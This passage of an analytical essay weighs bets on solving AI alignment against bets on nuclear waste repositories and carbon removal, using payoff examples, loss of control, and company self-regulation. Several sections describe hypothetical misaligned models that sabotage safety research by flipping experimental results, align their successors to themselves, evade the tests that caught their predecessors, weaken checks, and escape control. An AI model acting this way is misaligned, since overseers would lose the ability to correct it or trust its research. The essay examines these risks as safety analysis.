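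If this is how the bet on AI fails, the failure would develop over years or decades, as climate change does. It might still be hard to recognise. Output could grow quickly while people's influence shrank, so the usual measures of economic success would be misleading. Kulveit and co-authors want researchers to develop measures of human influence that would reveal the trend. An obvious candidate is the share of national income that goes to workers, which statisticians already publish. But it also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so economists would argue for years about what a fall meant.

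The argument is speculative, and it depends on people failing to use their political power while they still have it. Democracies have redistributed income before, and voters who saw their wages disappear would have strong reasons to demand it again. But the harm it describes would be slow, and a company's alignment tests would not detect it, because every individual system might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

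## What can still be done when the fix does not arrive

A fallback is whatever people can still do to limit the harm if the fix they were counting on does not arrive. If no repository opens, operators can keep spent fuel in storage. If carbon removal falls short, people can adapt to a warmer world and keep trying to cool it. If alignment fails, the options depend on whether anyone can still shut down or correct the misaligned system. A good fallback can make it sensible to bet on a fix that probably won't arrive, but a planner may need near certainty if there isn't one.

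### Casks in place of a repository

American reactor designers expected used fuel to stay in a cooling pool for a few years at most before going to a reprocessing plant, which would separate out the reusable part. Commercial reprocessing never succeeded in the United States, so the pools began to fill, and in 1986 utilities started loading older fuel into dry casks.

A dry storage cask holds spent fuel in a sealed metal cylinder inside a thick shell of metal or concrete that blocks the radiation. It needs no fans or pumps, and typically gives off less heat than a home heating system. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Dry Cask Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, as of 2023 dry storage had released no radiation that affected the public or contaminated the environment. The NRC approves the casks, so it isn't a neutral judge, but nearly four decades without a harmful release is a good record.

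The lifespan of casks is less certain. The NRC licenses and renews them for up to 40 years at a time, with no limit on the total. Its *Spent Fuel Storage in Pools and Dry Casks* expresses confidence that fuel can be stored safely for at least 60 years after a reactor's licence ends, or 120 years in all for a reactor licensed for 60. The steel may last much longer. At Diablo Canyon, on the Californian coast, researchers found salt on the canisters but estimated that it would take more than 1,800 years to crack one open. But that estimate covers only one kind of corrosion at one site, and inspectors cannot look inside a welded canister once it is full.

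If a cask did fail, the damage would probably stay local. The NRC sees no credible accident with widespread consequences beyond the site, because a cask lacks the energy to scatter its contents over a large area. Workers might still have to repack the fuel, and the pool they would have used is gone once the owner has dismantled the plant. In its 2014 study of storage without a repository, the NRC therefore assumed that operators will build a transfer station at every site.

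The same study contains enough unit costs for a rough estimate of what indefinite storage would cost. A store at a reactor site costs $6.4 million a year to run, and buying and loading a cask that holds 10 tonnes costs $1.34 million. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 75 plants with fuel on site, as World Nuclear News' *GAO calls on Congress to break used fuel disposal impasse* reports. For the present 90,000 tonnes, the yearly cost would be about

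- 75 × $6.4 million = $480 million to run the stores, and
- 9,000 × $1.34 million ÷ 100 ≈ $120 million to replace every cask once a century.

That makes $600 million a year in 2014 prices, excluding the transfer stations, new storage pads and any further fuel. At a 3% discount rate, paying that amount every year forever has a present value of only $20 billion. Discounting makes perpetual storage look affordable, much as it makes late carbon removal look cheap. But the $20 billion would pay for perpetual storage only if someone set it aside and no later generation spent it on anything else.

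Fewer, larger stores would cost much less. The NRC put the running cost of a 40,000-tonne store at $11.6 million a year when no fuel is arriving or leaving, so three of them could hold the present stock for about $35 million a year. In 2006 the agency licensed a store of that size on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians in Utah, but the state opposed it and it was never built.

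Taxpayers are already paying for the delay. The government had contracted to start collecting the fuel by 1998, and utilities sued when it didn't. Federal payments had reached $11.1 billion by fiscal 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2025), and the government's estimated remaining liability had risen from $22.6 billion to $37.6 billion in ten years. Over roughly the same period, Congress gave the department's spent fuel programme less than $1 billion. By September 2025 the remaining liability was $38.6 billion, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *Today's Highlights & What to Know This Week*.

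Dry storage is therefore an expensive but good fallback. It keeps the fuel contained, and a repository that opens in 2100 could still take the fuel. Dry storage has probably also made the repository easier to postpone, because no Congress has faced an emergency that only a repository could end.

### What cooling down again would restore

The fallback for the climate is weaker. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and co-authors examined what would recover if the world passed 1.5°C of warming and later cooled. Compared with staying at the peak temperature, cooling would slow sea level rise and limit the loss of ice and permafrost over the following centuries.

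It would not undo all the effects of the overshoot, however. Each century spent above 1.5°C would add about 40 centimetres to sea level by 2300. Regional climates could also remain different after the global average temperature came back down, and nobody can bring back the people or species lost in the hotter decades. A city has to build its sea wall high enough for the peak water level, whether or not the water later falls.

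Schleussner and co-authors also doubt that temperatures would fall on schedule. The climate may turn out to be more sensitive than the central estimates, or thawing ground may release more carbon than expected. To guard against such outcomes, they recommend having the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide beyond what ordinary plans require, though they doubt that the world can build it. This exposes an awkward feature of the climate fallback, which is that the way to recover from too little carbon removal is more carbon removal. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, cooling the world by a tenth of a degree means removing

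0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 billion tonnes.

That is a hundred years of removal at today's rate, and the cooling starts only once removal exceeds all remaining emissions.

*Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C* (Lilian Schuster and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for glaciers. It simulated a world that warms to 3°C by about 2150 and returns to 1.5°C by 2300. Glaciers in that world lost about 16% more mass by 2200, and 11% more by 2500, than they would have if warming had stopped at 1.5°C. Regrowing glaciers also store water as ice, so some rivers downstream would run lower during the recovery.

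Governments could instead cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. But they would have to keep spraying for as long as the carbon stayed in the air, and if they stopped, much of the warming the particles had masked would return within a decade or two.

Carbon removal that arrives fifty years late or at half the planned scale still leaves people better off than no removal would, and later generations can keep adding to it.

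### Systems that people can withdraw

Most AI failures so far have had an easy fallback. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company deleted the posts and changed the chatbot's instructions. When UK AISI found that its test agents had attacked outsiders, it stopped every run within an hour.

This kind of recovery is possible only if somebody notices the fault, the developer controls the computers on which the system runs, and its customers can manage without the system. It also requires a sound earlier version to return to, or a way of retraining the system that removes the fault instead of just hiding it.

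Each of these can fail. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't recall the copies others have downloaded. A system with strong hacking skills might copy itself to machines its developer doesn't control. Firms and governments that have replaced their staff with AI may find shutting it down too disruptive to consider, even when they know it is faulty.

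Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct a system that is working against them. If the system is much more capable than they are, the loss may be permanent. If researchers discovered a correct alignment method a year later, it would be of little use, because nobody could apply it to the system already in charge.

The best fallback for AI therefore has to come before the failure. Carlsmith distinguishes a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built so far, from its "safety range", the most powerful system it could build safely. Alignment research extends the safety range. If that research stalls, people can still avoid disaster by keeping the frontier within the existing range. They would give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure".

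Holding back in this way is the closest AI equivalent to dry-cask storage. People would keep using the systems they can handle and leave the rest for later. Carlsmith also lists what they could do in the meantime, such as using weaker AI to study alignment, looking for designs that are easier to inspect, or banning only autonomous general-purpose agents. The most speculative option is whole brain emulation, running a copy of a person's brain on a computer in the hope of getting a fast researcher with human motives. As he understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about alignment, favour a global halt followed by some enhancement of human abilities.

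Nuclear waste can be stored in casks after a repository has failed to open, when everyone can see that the casks are necessary, but restraint in AI works only if people choose it before they know whether alignment will fail.

### The same odds with different fallbacks

A simple example with invented values shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose a planner has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.7 that the fix will come. Deferring means going ahead at full speed and relying on the fix, and it is worth 100 if the fix comes. A cautious plan is worth 80 in that case because it gives up some of the benefit. In this example, betting on alignment differs from betting on waste disposal or carbon removal only in what happens if the fix doesn't come.

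| | Fix comes (0.7) | Fix doesn't come (0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, deferring | 100 | −1,000 | −230 |
| AI, cautious plan | 80 | −100 | 26 |
| Waste, deferring | 100 | −20 | 64 |
| Waste, cautious plan | 80 | −5 | 54.5 |

Deferring on AI has a 70% chance of gaining 100 and a 30% chance of losing 1,000, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230. If the planner is equally confident of a fix for both problems, they should defer on waste and be cautious about AI.

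The break-even credence is the value of *p*, the chance that the fix comes, at which the two plans are equally good. Deferring gains an extra 20 with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *p* it loses an extra *D*, the difference between the two payoffs when the fix doesn't come. So deferring is better when

20*p* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (20 + *D*).

For AI, *D* is 900 and the break-even credence is 900/920, or about 0.98. For waste, *D* is 15 and the break-even credence is 15/35, or about 0.43. A climate plan would probably fall between the two. If the loss from failure were 150 after deferring and 50 after caution, *D* would be 100 and the break-even credence would be 100/120, or about 0.83.

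Planners will disagree about most of these inputs. The table below changes one payoff at a time in the AI example.

| Change to the AI example | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| Failure after deferring is ten times worse (−10,000) | 0.998 |
| Caution gives up half the benefit (pays 50, not 80) | 0.95 |
| Developers can recover from failure after deferring (−150) | 0.71 |

The benefits lost by slowing down have little effect on whether to defer. Someone who thinks slowing down would sacrifice half the benefits of AI still needs to be 95% confident that alignment will be solved before deferring. Whether failure is recoverable matters most. If failure is valued at −150, the two plans are almost equal for a planner who puts the probability of solving alignment at 0.7. People who agree about that probability can therefore disagree completely about what to do if they disagree about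 how recoverable failure is.

The waste figures are also open to dispute, because a loss of 20 assumes that casks keep working and someone keeps replacing them. A critic who expects institutions to collapse within a few centuries would put the loss much higher, which could remove the case for deferring.

The example also assumes that the chance of a fix stays at 0.7, although the plan itself may change it. If caution gave researchers more time and raised the chance to 0.8, the cautious AI plan would score 44 instead of 26. An opponent could reply that a careless rival might overtake a cautious leader, which would lower the chance.

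### Planning for the easy world

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the lack of a fallback. They argue that if alignment is hard, everyone is doomed whatever anyone does, so plans matter only if alignment is easy, and people should act as if it is. This argument is called "playing to your outs". In poker, an out is a card that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one. A player who can win only with a heart should play as though a heart is coming, because nothing they do will matter if it isn't.

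The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake expressed the choice as a comparison of two products:

- the probability that alignment is hard × the value people can achieve if it is hard, and
- the probability that alignment is easy × the value people can achieve if it is easy.

Planning as if alignment is easy, or "playing to your outs", makes sense if almost nothing of value can be achieved in a world where it is hard. Leake accepted the method but rejected the conclusion, because Leake thought the hard world was very likely and had a research plan that seemed workable there. Leake also warned against taking comfort in assumptions that are probably false. One reader replied that the evidence had convinced optimists that alignment really was easy, so they weren't playing to their outs. The argument for playing to outs gives no evidence that alignment is easy.

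Leake's comparison needs one refinement. For someone choosing what to work on, "value" should mean the difference their work makes, since an easy world may turn out well without them. Take the earlier two-world example, with a probability of 0.6 for the easy world and 0.4 for the hard one. Suppose that research suited to the easy world would raise the chance of success there from 0.90 to 0.92, and that research suited to the hard world would raise it there from 0.05 to 0.10. The overall gains are

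0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020.

Working on the hard world is better here, even though that world is less likely and success in it is unlikely. The opposite is true if no research can help in the hard world, but that claim needs its own argument, because a low chance of success doesn't establish it.

A company may justify going ahead by arguing that the hard world is lost anyway. In the payoff example, this means the cautious plan also ends at −1,000 when the fix doesn't come. On that assumption, deferring is better by 20 if the fix comes and no worse if it doesn't, so it is the better choice at any credence above zero that the fix will come.

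Now suppose that stopping might help. Let *s* be the chance that the cautious plan averts the disaster in a hard world, so that the loss is 100 instead of 1,000. At a credence of 0.7, the cautious plan scores

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × [−100*s* − 1,000(1 − *s*)] = −244 + 270*s*.

Deferring scores −230, so caution is better if *s*, the chance that stopping works, is more than 14/270, or about 0.05. Above that threshold, these payoffs no longer support acting as if alignment is easy. A company might still believe that its own restraint has a lower chance of working, because rivals would carry on. A government that could stop several companies at once would find it much harder to argue that its chance was so low.

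Carlsmith objects to this attitude more directly. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that alignment is extremely hard, and complains that many approaches seem to imply "and if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". He thinks it is well worth improving the odds if the problem is that hard, and restraint can do that even when alignment research can't.

Carlsmith recommends looking for whatever most improves civilisation's handling of the problem for the effort involved, considering easy and hard scenarios together, rather than planning only for the worst case. People who insist on provably safe AI may neglect easier measures that would help in most scenarios. Someone determined to survive even a breakthrough that let anybody build a superintelligence on an old phone might end up favouring a very coercive world government.

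### Whether developers can fail and try again

The entry of −1,000 assumes that a failure of alignment is close to final. A commenter on Hubinger's essay disputed this, arguing that alignment is much easier than people expected because developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". The commenter said that AI developers learned from MechaHitler, just as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. The commenter also argued that no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to overcome everyone else, because training is enormously expensive, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has so far been smooth.

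The commenter compared alignment bootstrapping to a proof by induction that starts from Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model the commenter considered well aligned. Each new model is weaker than the one overseeing it for much of its training, so developers can instil good values early. If something goes wrong, they can look for the problem using the previous model, tools for detecting deception inside the network, and the new model's written reasoning.

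Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, that it had a reasonable chance of working, and that a single new model was unlikely to be able to seize power. But he replied that a misaligned model wouldn't need to, because developers will probably use it to design its successor. If it can align the successor to itself instead of to people, a more capable system can pursue its goals for it. It might do this by sabotaging safety research, which could be as simple as reversing the sign of some experimental results. That takes so little thought that it might not show up in the model's written reasoning.

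If a misaligned model has helped to train and test the next one, the failure may carry over into the second attempt. Hubinger identifies this risk in his reply, and it has no counterpart in nuclear waste disposal or carbon removal. Engineers can learn from a corroded cask's failure and start again because the cask has no influence over the design of the next one.

Retries help only with failures that somebody notices, and an example with invented numbers shows how much detection could matter. Suppose developers pass the work on through 20 generations of models, and each handover independently has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned successor. If people catch and correct 80% of these failures, 1% of handovers go wrong unnoticed, and the chance of reaching the end without an uncorrected failure is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the models doing the checking have weakened the checks, so that people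 catch and correct only 20%, the chance falls to 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

Hubinger expected the gap between successive models to keep growing because he saw progress as exponential. One reader objected that this depends on the measure used. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen roughly in a straight line. Hubinger replied that AI revenue was also growing exponentially, but admitted it was hard to say what this meant for oversight. A reader also argued that if developers cross-checked research carefully and set traps, a model trying to sabotage it would have to reason at length to avoid being caught, which would make it easier to detect.

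The commenter also relied on an experiment in which AI helped people with little expertise successfully supervise a stronger model. A critic replied that people and AI do better together because they currently have different strengths, and that this advantage may disappear once AI is better at everything.

The record so far supports the commenter, since developers have been able to correct the failures they have found. But those failures involved models too weak to prevent correction, and Hubinger worries about failures that nobody finds. His own company is also moving towards the situation he described as it hands more of its research to Claude. Cross-checks that don't depend on the suspect model are therefore much more useful than another round of testing by closely related models.

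### An easy problem with only one attempt

Michael Dickens argues that even an easy alignment problem could be fatal. Hubinger wrote that developers were up to the challenge if alignment was only as hard as building a steam engine on Olah's scale of difficulty. Dickens disagrees, because the inventors of the steam engine had room to make mistakes.

Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump in 1698. It had faults, and he gave up improving it, but later inventors made the design practical. In 1769 the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle after four years of work. He gave it no brakes, which stationary pumps had never needed, and is said to have driven it into a wall.

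Dickens asks the reader to imagine having Cugnot's job of building a vehicle in 1765, except that the builder dies if the vehicle has a serious fault. The builder can study every existing pump but has never heard of brakes or steering. The builder would probably die, even though the engineering is no harder than it was for Cugnot.

How much effort a problem requires is separate from how many attempts it allows. People who call steam engines an easy problem take for granted that engineers could try again after a failure.

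In Dickens's AI version, a company aligns a system that is nearly powerful enough to be dangerous. The company learns to detect deception in that system, fixes the faults it finds, and scales up to superintelligence. Its methods then fail. Small adjustments would have fixed them, but the new system evades the tests that caught its predecessor and escapes before anyone can make those adjustments. Dickens thinks using AI to do the alignment research doesn't remove this danger, because the method is untried and people may be unable to tell whether it is working.

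His argument depends on a large enough jump between the last system people can correct and the first they can't. The commenter expects many small steps instead, and Cugnot's story can support either view. As Dickens says, the missing brakes were a new kind of fault that no work on pumps would have revealed. But the vehicle was slow, and its builder survived to learn from the crash. For AI, it matters whether a new kind of fault first appears in a system weak enough for people to survive the mistake. That is less likely if a system behaves well until it expects misbehaving to succeed.

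Dickens accepts that people would probably be all right if alignment were easy and the methods developed on weaker systems also worked on a superintelligence. Even then, he roughly estimates a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI. He also doubts that the methods will carry over.

He also describes a disaster that could happen without any technical surprise, in which a company knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work because it takes time and the company fears a competitor will finish first. He writes that a sufficiently careful developer in the lead would reduce this risk, but that none of the leading companies has credibly shown it would do the right thing when the time came.

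## Who controls the hazard, the fix and the judgement that it works

The last of the three proposed differences is that AI developers control both the hazard and the fix. An American electricity company can't open a nuclear waste repository, and few oil companies can remove their customers' emissions from the air. But the companies building ever more capable AI also employ many of the people trying to align it. How much that helps depends on who judges whether the fix is good enough and who suffers if it isn't.

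| | Creates the hazard | Supplies the fix | Judges the fix | Bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear waste | Electricity companies | The federal government | The NRC | Taxpayers and towns with stored fuel |
| Carbon dioxide | Fossil-fuel producers and their customers | Mostly forest owners and new companies | Governments, buyers and private certifiers | Later generations, especially the poor |
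| AI | Developers | Mostly the same developers | Mostly the same developers | Potentially everyone |

### The bargain of 1982

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made disposal the federal government's job. Electricity companies would keep producing spent fuel and pay for its disposal, while the Department of Energy would find a site, build a repository and take the fuel. The fee was a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, so a large reactor generating 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year owed $8 million a year. Reactor owners had to sign a contract with the department to get or keep a licence. In return, the department promised to start taking their fuel by 31 January 1998.

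The Department of Energy examined nine possible sites and narrowed them to three. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Unlocking U.S. Nuclear Growth Requires a Waste Strategy* recounts that in 1987 Congress cited high costs and told the department to go ahead with Yucca Mountain alone.

The department had argued that it owed the companies nothing until a repository opened, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the 1998 deadline applied regardless. When 1998 came, the department had nowhere to put the fuel, and companies sued for the cost of storing fuel they had paid the government to remove. Those lawsuits led to the $11.1 billion in federal payments cited earlier. Another court barred the department from compensating the companies out of their own fees, so taxpayers fund the damages.

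The companies kept paying the fee until 2014. The law required the department to check that the fee matched the cost of disposal. With no repository planned, the department estimated that the fund might end up anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion over. A court found that range useless and ordered the department to propose ending the fee. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics, the government had collected about $22 billion and spent about $11.5 billion, and more than $51 billion remains. About $40 billion of that must therefore be interest. The department can't spend the fund unless Congress votes to release it.

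Under this arrangement, nobody who could have sped up the repository had a strong financial reason to do so. The companies making the waste had fairly little to lose if no repository opened, because their fee didn't rise as the project fell behind and, after 1998, the government covered much of their storage bill. The department was responsible for the repository but couldn't overcome Nevada's opposition, and its officials didn't pay the damages.

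### A carbon debt with no debtor

Responsibility for carbon removal is even more scattered. A power company earns revenue from the coal it burns today, but a climate plan that relies on removing the carbon dioxide in 2075 usually doesn't specify who will do it, and the company may no longer exist by then.

A carbon price can make emitters pay for removal, but it works less well once the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits, as overshoot plans require. Suppose that in 2075 people emit 5 billion tonnes and remove 10 billion, and that removal costs $200 a tonne, or $2 trillion for the year. Charging emitters $200 a tonne would raise only $1 trillion. Taxpayers would have to pay the other $1 trillion to remove gas that other people emitted decades earlier.

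In *Operationalizing the net-negative carbon economy* (2021), Johannes Bednar and colleagues proposed that a company emitting beyond the carbon budget take on a legal debt to remove the same amount later, and pay interest in the meantime. The interest would make delay expensive for the company. Regulators would still have to deal with companies that went bankrupt before the debt came due.

Some emitters pay for removal themselves. The American oil company Occidental backs a direct air capture plant in Texas designed to capture up to 500,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. But no general rule requires emitters to remove as much as they emit, and the people who stand to lose most had no part in the decision. The auditors who check carbon credits aren't always independent, because the projects selling the credits usually pay them.

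### Companies that bury their own waste

In Finland's nuclear industry, as in AI, the same companies control the hazard and the fix. Two Finnish nuclear power companies own Posiva, the builder of Finland's spent-fuel repository, Onkalo, and Finnish law makes reactor owners responsible for disposing of their own waste and paying for it. Sweden has a similar system. Finland has come closer than any other country to burying its spent fuel. The United States, which separated the job of running reactors from the job of disposing of their waste, has no repository for spent fuel.

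Nuclear waste disposal in Finland differs from AI alignment in who judges the result. Posiva couldn't declare its Onkalo repository safe by itself. It had to convince STUK, a separate regulator, and then it needed a licence from the government.

American nuclear policy once lacked that separation. The Atomic Energy Commission, which chose the leaky salt mine at Lyons, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to the new NRC, largely because critics thought one agency couldn't do both jobs properly. AI developers' position is more like the commission's than Posiva's.

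### What developers could do with their control

AI developers control both the hazard and the fix, which gives them an option that reactor owners and oil companies lack. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and a handful of companies could decide not to train systems beyond a certain level until they knew how to align them. The worst hazard would then not exist, though existing models would still pose some risk, especially those whose weights anyone can download. By contrast, if every reactor closed tomorrow, about 95,000 tonnes of American spent fuel would still need disposal, and if all emissions stopped, the carbon dioxide already in the air would keep the planet warmer for centuries.

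The same companies decide whether they have met their own condition, and a favourable decision can be worth billions. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest ever initial public offering, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even an honest company can set the standard too low, because it doesn't bear the whole loss.

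The inequality from the first section shows how. Going ahead is worthwhile if *p*, the chance that alignment works, exceeds *L* / (*B* + *L*), where *B* is the benefit of success and *L* the loss from failure. With invented numbers, suppose that a company gains 10 from success and can lose at most 40, which is everything it owns. For society as a whole, success is worth 20 and failure costs 980. The two thresholds are

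- for the company, 40 / (10 + 40) = 0.80, and
- for society, 980 / (20 + 980) = 0.98.

A company that honestly puts the chance of success at 0.9 should go ahead by its own calculation, even though that chance is far too low for everyone else. A more accurate estimate of *p* wouldn't remove this conflict. A more public-spirited company might count other people's losses as its own, but that would go against its investors' interests.

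### Laws that demanded the fix first

Two governments tried to require by law that a solution for nuclear waste come before new reactors could run. Sweden's Stipulation Act of 1977 barred owners from loading fuel into a new reactor until they had shown how and where they could store its highly radioactive waste with absolute safety. Their plan could cover either the spent fuel itself or the waste left after reprocessing.

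The power companies wanted to start their nearly finished reactors, so they set up a joint research project at once. It published its first disposal plan by the end of the year. In 1978 the government asked for more drilling to show that Sweden had suitable rock, and in 1979 the next government accepted the evidence. By 1985 Sweden had started six more reactors, and parliament had replaced the act with a broader law.

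The act did not make anyone build a repository before producing more waste. Officials had to decide what "absolute safety" could mean for something that existed only on paper. The government approved a repository only in 2022, and construction began in 2025. But the act got reactor owners to pay for serious research early, and that research produced KBS-3, the design of copper canisters and clay that Posiva used at Onkalo.

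A 1976 California law bars the state from approving new nuclear plants until its energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for permanent waste disposal. The law exempted plants already under way, such as Diablo Canyon. In 1978 the commission concluded that no such technology existed. Power companies argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California could refuse plants on economic grounds. Without disposal, a reactor might have to close early and leave its customers to pay the costs.

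California has approved no new nuclear plant since. The law limited new waste to fuel used at the exempt plants, but did almost nothing to bring disposal closer. The companies that wanted new reactors couldn't build a federal repository themselves. Finland's success doesn't satisfy the condition, because an American agency has to give the approval.

The Swedish law led to research because the companies it restrained were able to do it. AI developers can also do alignment research, so a law making alignment a condition of further scaling would probably move money and people into that work. It could also repeat the Swedish act's weakness by letting companies continue once they had a convincing plan. That mistake would be more serious with AI, because Swedish reactors could run safely for decades while engineers worked on disposal, whereas a superintelligence would have to be aligned from the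 start.

### A promise the company could withdraw

Anthropic once imposed such a condition on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

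Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the new policy. The thresholds had proved hard to apply. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results persuaded few people, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

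Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

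Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's warning that developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

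The case for the change depends mostly on this argument about rivals. A promise to pause matters only when safeguards aren't ready, so discovering that they might not be is a reason to keep the promise. Ambiguous test results don't settle whether the change was right either. Under California's law, new reactors can't be approved without a positive finding, so uncertainty counts against them. Anthropic had likewise applied stricter safeguards when it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it could have treated a pause the same way.

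The argument about rivals is harder to dismiss. Other Swedish power companies couldn't overtake one that was waiting for permission to load its reactor, because the same law applied to all of them. Anthropic's promise applied only to itself, so if it stopped, its customers and some of its researchers could go to less careful developers. But every leading developer can use this argument, which gives each of them a reason to continue however dangerous the technology becomes.

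The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It introduces a published list of safety goals, which the company calls nonbinding, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. These may reveal more than the old policy did, but they don't include the old rule about when to stop.

Anthropic can still choose to hold back after dropping the rule, and sometimes does. When the policy lawyer Nathan Calvin listed ways in which the company had put competition ahead of safety, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with costly choices it had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the exchange, Zvi accepts that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Outsiders can no longer point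 to a condition that obliges the company to hold back.

### Making the fix out of the hazard

Alignment bootstrapping, the plan to use AI for alignment research, ties the fix even more closely to the hazard. The systems meant to solve alignment are the same kind as those that need aligning, and they become more useful for this research as they become more dangerous.

Reprocessing is the nearest nuclear equivalent, because it makes new fuel out of spent fuel. The National Center for Energy Analytics, which favours reprocessing, says the process used in France and Russia cuts the volume of highly radioactive waste by three-quarters but still leaves some that needs permanent disposal. But unlike spent fuel, a misaligned AI could sabotage the research meant to correct it.

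Dickens, who gave the plan its name, has two objections to it that don't depend on sabotage. One is that companies are relying on an untried method to solve a problem of unknown difficulty. By planning to have AI solve alignment, they admit that they don't expect to solve it themselves. He thinks they should therefore assume the problem is harder than it looks and the method less effective. He compares them to a space agency that has only wooden rockets and is encouraged by its move from maple to oak.

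Dickens has some sympathy for a company that thinks its rivals would do something even worse. But he says such a company should call its plan dangerous, say that it would prefer a coordinated halt, and push for one. He argues that companies make the coordination they say is missing less likely when they make the plan sound acceptable. Amodei did part of this in September 2026, when he called on the industry to improve AI more slowly.

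His other objection is that companies may not use the AI for alignment once they have it. They already assign most of their human researchers to making AI more capable, and a leading company with a rival a few months behind will have the same reason to do this with AI researchers. If companies would switch to safety at the critical moment, he thinks they should show it by prioritizing safety now.

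One reader replied that the share of researchers working on alignment might not need to change. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them on alignment, and AI gives it the equivalent of 100,000. At the same 5% share, alignment would have the equivalent of 5,000. The reader argued that alignment work would speed up along with everything else, and perhaps by more if a shortage of computing power held back other AI research. A small share therefore need not fail, though alignment may still get harder faster than its workforce grows.

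### Carlsmith's case for trying

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks safe automation has "a real shot", though he finds failure quite plausible. His argument starts with an intermediate goal, AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP, which would then make the remaining work much faster. The MVP might be possible even if people couldn't build an aligned superintelligence directly.

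People could get this help without handing over control. They could keep checking the research as it came out and step in when something looked wrong.

The difficulty is telling good research from bad. Carlsmith divides research by how people check it:

- In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a clear measurement improved. Much research on making AI more capable is like this.
- In normal science, they use experiments, predictions and proofs. A lot of alignment research is like this too.
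- In conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think about it. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement here, and some alignment research is of this kind.

He proposes automating the alignment research that people can test and using the results to make the rest easier to judge. For example, automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments on detecting scheming, or on whether a system that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't. Companies will also want to solve these evaluation problems for commercial reasons, because the same problems make other valuable work harder to automate.

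Automating alignment research could still fail if the AI schemes, because it could withhold its best ideas or quietly corrupt results. It could also fail for lack of time, computing power or staff. Carlsmith has no clever answer to these shortages beyond doing the work and making the time. He therefore thinks restraint in building more capable systems is extremely important, even if automation succeeds.

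### What automated researchers have managed

The evidence so far fits his division quite well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Together with the experiment on weak supervision in the first section, this is good evidence that AI can improve alignment when someone has already defined the fault and how to measure it.

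Judging research is going much less well. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score 60% or more on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of skill, especially since it is the highest score among several models. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and reported that two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

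A simple example shows why this matters for bootstrapping. Suppose that AI produces eight research proposals and a judge compares them in pairs, knockout-style, until one is left. The best proposal has to survive three comparisons. If each is independent and the judge is as accurate as in the test, the best proposal wins

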